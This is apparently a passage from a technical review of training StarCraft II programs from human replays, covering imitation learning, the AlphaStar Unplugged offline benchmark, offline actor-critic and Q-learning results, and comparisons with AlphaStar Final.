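| The same, with human build orders and army compositions as a guide | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy added only 84 points to it. Another 380 came from adding a penalty, throughout training, that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy. Without this penalty, a program can give up any strategy that happens to lose against its current opponents and may never try it again. The human build orders served a similar purpose by keeping the program practising openings it wouldn't have chosen itself.

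In these fairly short training runs, the replays were therefore useful mainly as a lasting guide to what is worth trying.

Michał Opanowicz repeated the two stages on a home computer for *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*. Imitation training took about a week on one graphics card. The table gives average win rates against the three built-in races, each based on 300 matches.

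| Training | Against Easy | Against Medium | Against Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 63% | 20% | 2% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying | 98% | 64% | 4% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning mixed with more imitation training | 95% | 50% | 15% |

The second program trained against Easy and Medium opponents and improved greatly against those same levels. The third trained only against an Easy Zerg opponent and had no penalty. It learned a simple early attack with waves of about ten Zealots, which also won some matches against the Hard level. Opanowicz's reinforcement learning used only about 16 million observations, so a small amount of new play was enough to improve an imitation policy a lot. But the training opponents were the built-in ones, so some of the gain may be tricks that work only against them.

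### The rules of AlphaStar Unplugged

Mathieu and colleagues wanted to know how well a program can play if it learns only from existing matches. Everyone who uses their benchmark must train only on the same 2.8 million episodes. Researchers may let a policy play to measure it or compare settings, but they may not use its win rate to decide when to stop training, because that would use new matches to choose the policy. As a guideline, each program trains on about 10 billion observations, or nearly three passes through the data. A single network has to play all three races on all ten maps, while AlphaStar had one network per race.

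A finished program plays against seven opponents, the built-in Elite level and six reference programs that the researchers trained themselves. They report three results:

- the win rate against Elite
- an Elo rating, on a scale where Elite has 1,000 points
- "robustness", which shows how the program does against its most difficult opponent

The published formula for robustness subtracts a program's lowest win rate from one, which would give the best programs the worst scores. The published scores make sense only if they are the lowest win rates. The strongest reference program scores 50% because its hardest opponent is a copy of itself.

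### More matches or better players

Before comparing learning methods, Mathieu and colleagues tested which matches a policy should copy. All win rates below are against the Elite level.

| Main training | Episodes | Fine-tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | none | 84% |
| Players above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | none | 65% |
| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | none | 51% |
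| Players above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players above 6,200 | 89% |

Copying only the best players made the policy worse, because so few of their matches exist. Training usually covers 10 billion observations, which is about three passes through the full dataset but nearly 250 through the best players' 32,447 episodes. With that much repetition, the network can memorise the matches instead of learning rules that apply to new ones. Top players' matches also seldom show how to recover from a beginner's mistake, which a network that copies them imperfectly needs to learn.

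Keeping only the wins halved the data again and probably improved its quality very little, since the losers were top players too.

Fine-tuning avoids the choice between more replays and better ones. The network first learns the whole game from all players' replays, then trains on the best players' replays with much smaller changes per step. Mathieu and colleagues also give every network the recorded player's rating as an input and set it to the highest value when the network plays. The first policy in the table was therefore already set to play like a top player, and fine-tuning still improved its play.

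Another experiment varied the number of episodes without selecting for skill. Training on a tenth of them, about 280,000, gave nearly the same win rate as training on the full set, but with far fewer than that the win rate fell considerably. A laboratory with little storage could therefore discard 90% of the episodes with little loss in win rate. Ten times as many matches of the same kind would probably not have improved this network much. The researchers trained only one network per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

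Changing how the finished policy chooses its actions helped about as much as fine-tuning. Mathieu and colleagues raised each of the network's probabilities to the power of 1.25 and rescaled them before drawing an action. Two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% then have 94% and 6%, and very unlikely options become even rarer. The imitation policy's win rate rose from 84% to 88%, and the fine-tuned policy's from 90% to 95%. The change probably helped because many of the unlikely options are mistakes, and even rare mistakes add up over 1,250 decisions per match. Justesen and Risi's bot did badly when it removed the unlikely options, so a moderate change seems to work best.

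### Learning from results without playing

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the results of the recorded matches. Mathieu and colleagues' most successful methods first train an imitation policy μ̂ and a value function V^μ, which predicts the result if the match continues as the recorded players would play it. They then use V^μ to improve on the imitation policy. V^μ predicts the eventual winner correctly at 72% of the recorded moments.

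In the method called offline actor-critic, each recorded command gets the weight

ρ × [r + γ V^μ(s_(t+1)) − V^μ(s_t)].

The bracket measures whether the player's prospects improved after the command. If the predicted result rises, for example from −0.1 to 0.1, the weight is positive and training makes the command more likely, and if it falls, training makes the command less likely. The reward r is zero until the last step, and the discount γ is close to 1. The factor ρ is the probability of the command under the new policy divided by its probability under the imitation policy. It corrects for the difference between what the recorded players chose and what the new policy would choose. For simplicity, the researchers improved only the action type and the delay this way and left the other parts of each action to the imitation policy.

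Ordinary actor-critic methods keep updating the value function to match the new policy (V^π). When Mathieu and colleagues did this, the win rate rose at first and then fell. As the new policy moved further from the recorded players, the value function had to estimate outcomes for play on which it had little or no data. In normal reinforcement learning, an overrated plan soon loses matches and the estimate comes down. Without new matches, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy goes on learning from the error. Keeping V^μ fixed prevented the collapse, because its estimates always describe recorded play. However, the policy can then improve by only about one step over the recorded players, since nothing evaluates the improved policy.

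This problem affects Q-learning even more. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action in every situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose 300 action types all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have random errors of typically 0.1. The highest estimate will be around 0.29, so the program picks an action because its value is overestimated. It then uses the inflated value to update its estimates for earlier situations. Offline Q-learning won none of its matches against the Elite level, and the usual improvements to the algorithm didn't help. Four methods that also use action values, but more cautiously, won 83% to 84%, about the same as plain imitation.

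To make the network imitate winners, the researchers gave it the match result as an input during training and set that input to "win" when it played. This made no difference either, and the network seemed not to use the input. When opponents are of similar strength, the result depends heavily on what the other player does, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular command was good.

The third successful approach was MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of actions and searches through possible continuations. At each decision it considered about 20 actions proposed by the imitation policy. Searching during play improved the results, but when the policy was trained on the actions the search selected, it ended up choosing only a few actions, whose values were overestimated.

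| Program | Elo | Robustness | Wins against Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in Elite opponent | 1,000 | 3% | 50% |
| Imitation policy | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| MuZero without search | 1,425 | 30% | 92% |
| Imitation policy with fine-tuning | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Offline actor-critic with reweighted updates | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| MuZero with search during play | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
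| AlphaStar's imitation policy, one network for all races | 1,171 | 8% | 75% |
| AlphaStar's imitation policy, one network per race, with fine-tuning | 1,545 | 44% | 94% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

Using match results clearly helped. The best offline program is 198 points ahead of plain imitation, which corresponds to winning 76% of matches against it. Its lead over the fine-tuned policy, which also used results to select winning games for training, is only 93 points, or 63% of matches. Mathieu and colleagues emphasise that their best programs beat AlphaStar's imitation policy at least 90% of the time, but that figure is for the version with one network for all races. A fine-tuned version with a separate network for each race is almost level with their best programs, without offline reinforcement learning. The benchmark's rules exclude it because a network that plays only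 one race has an easier task.

### The gap to AlphaStar Final

According to the Elo formula, the best offline program would win about one match in 3,000 against AlphaStar Final. The true gap is hard to measure because AlphaStar Final won practically every match against these opponents. Distinguishing a 99.9% win rate from a 99.999% one would take far more matches or stronger opponents, so AlphaStar Final's rating of 2,968 is only a rough figure.

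Mathieu and colleagues blame several properties of the data and the game. The recordings cover few of the possible actions, the result says little about the quality of play, and a single result has to account for more than a thousand decisions. They also mention that AlphaStar Final used several orders of magnitude more computing power. AlphaStar's published training speed gives an idea of the difference. Each of the twelve programs in its league processed about 50,000 observations per second for 44 days:

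50,000 × 86,400 × 44 ≈ 190 billion.

It used each observation twice, so it trained on about 95 billion different ones, 27 times as many as in the whole offline dataset. The league's agents together trained on over a trillion.

More computing power alone would not have closed the gap. The imitation policy without memory stopped improving after about 10 billion observations, and it did nearly as well when trained on a tenth of the matches as on all of them. The transformer was still improving at 20 billion, so a larger network with more training could probably learn more from the same replays. But it would still be learning from the same players, few of whom were at AlphaStar's level.

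AlphaStar's smaller experiments come closest to comparing new play with offline training at equal length. They limited reinforcement learning to 10 billion steps, which is also the guideline in AlphaStar Unplugged. New play raised the rating from 936 for imitation to 1,540, a gain of 604 points, compared with 198 for the best offline method. These gains are only roughly comparable, because the two rating scales are based on different opponents and one of the experiments used a single map and race. Each step of new play also takes more computation, because the game has to run. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a program can learn things from new matches that it can't learn from more training on old ones. In new matches, a program faces the consequences of its own mistakes, and its opponents look for weaknesses that no recorded player had the chance to exploit.

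To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to train an offline program with as much computing power as AlphaStar used, and nobody has published such an experiment. On present evidence, the new games AlphaStar played in training probably account for most of the gap, and producing them took much of its computing power.

Work on other games supports this. The Generals.io program by Straka and colleagues, which used no human matches, trained for only seven days on four graphics processors and then ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. In a simpler game, then, a program can find good strategies without human recordings. Recordings have proved useful in *Pokémon* battles, which also involve hidden information but offer far fewer choices per turn. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*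 (2025) reports that programs trained offline on human replays reached human level on the public ladder. The researchers then had their programs play one another and added these matches until the dataset held 5 million recorded battles, each from one player's side. This method lies between the two extremes, and the rules of AlphaStar Unplugged would not allow it, because the program still learns offline but partly from matches it helped to produce.

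### Replays in recent StarCraft programs

Some recent StarCraft II programs use language models instead of training on human replays. In JEV-Star, by Ma and colleagues, GPT-6 plans and JEV chooses the next action. It has won two games against the Elite level, too few to compare with the 88% win rate of Mathieu and colleagues' plain imitation policy. Language models have the advantage that they can start playing without StarCraft training data and take instructions in words.

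Researchers have also used replays to make a trained program easier to direct. *TacticCraft* starts from a network that can already play the full game and converts replays of Zerg against Zerg into build orders. One begins with an Overlord at 0:12, a second Hatchery at 0:48 and a Spawning Pool, the building that allows the first soldiers, at 1:09. A build order keeps only a few dozen of a player's thousand or more decisions, but it describes the strategy in a form that people can read and a program can follow.
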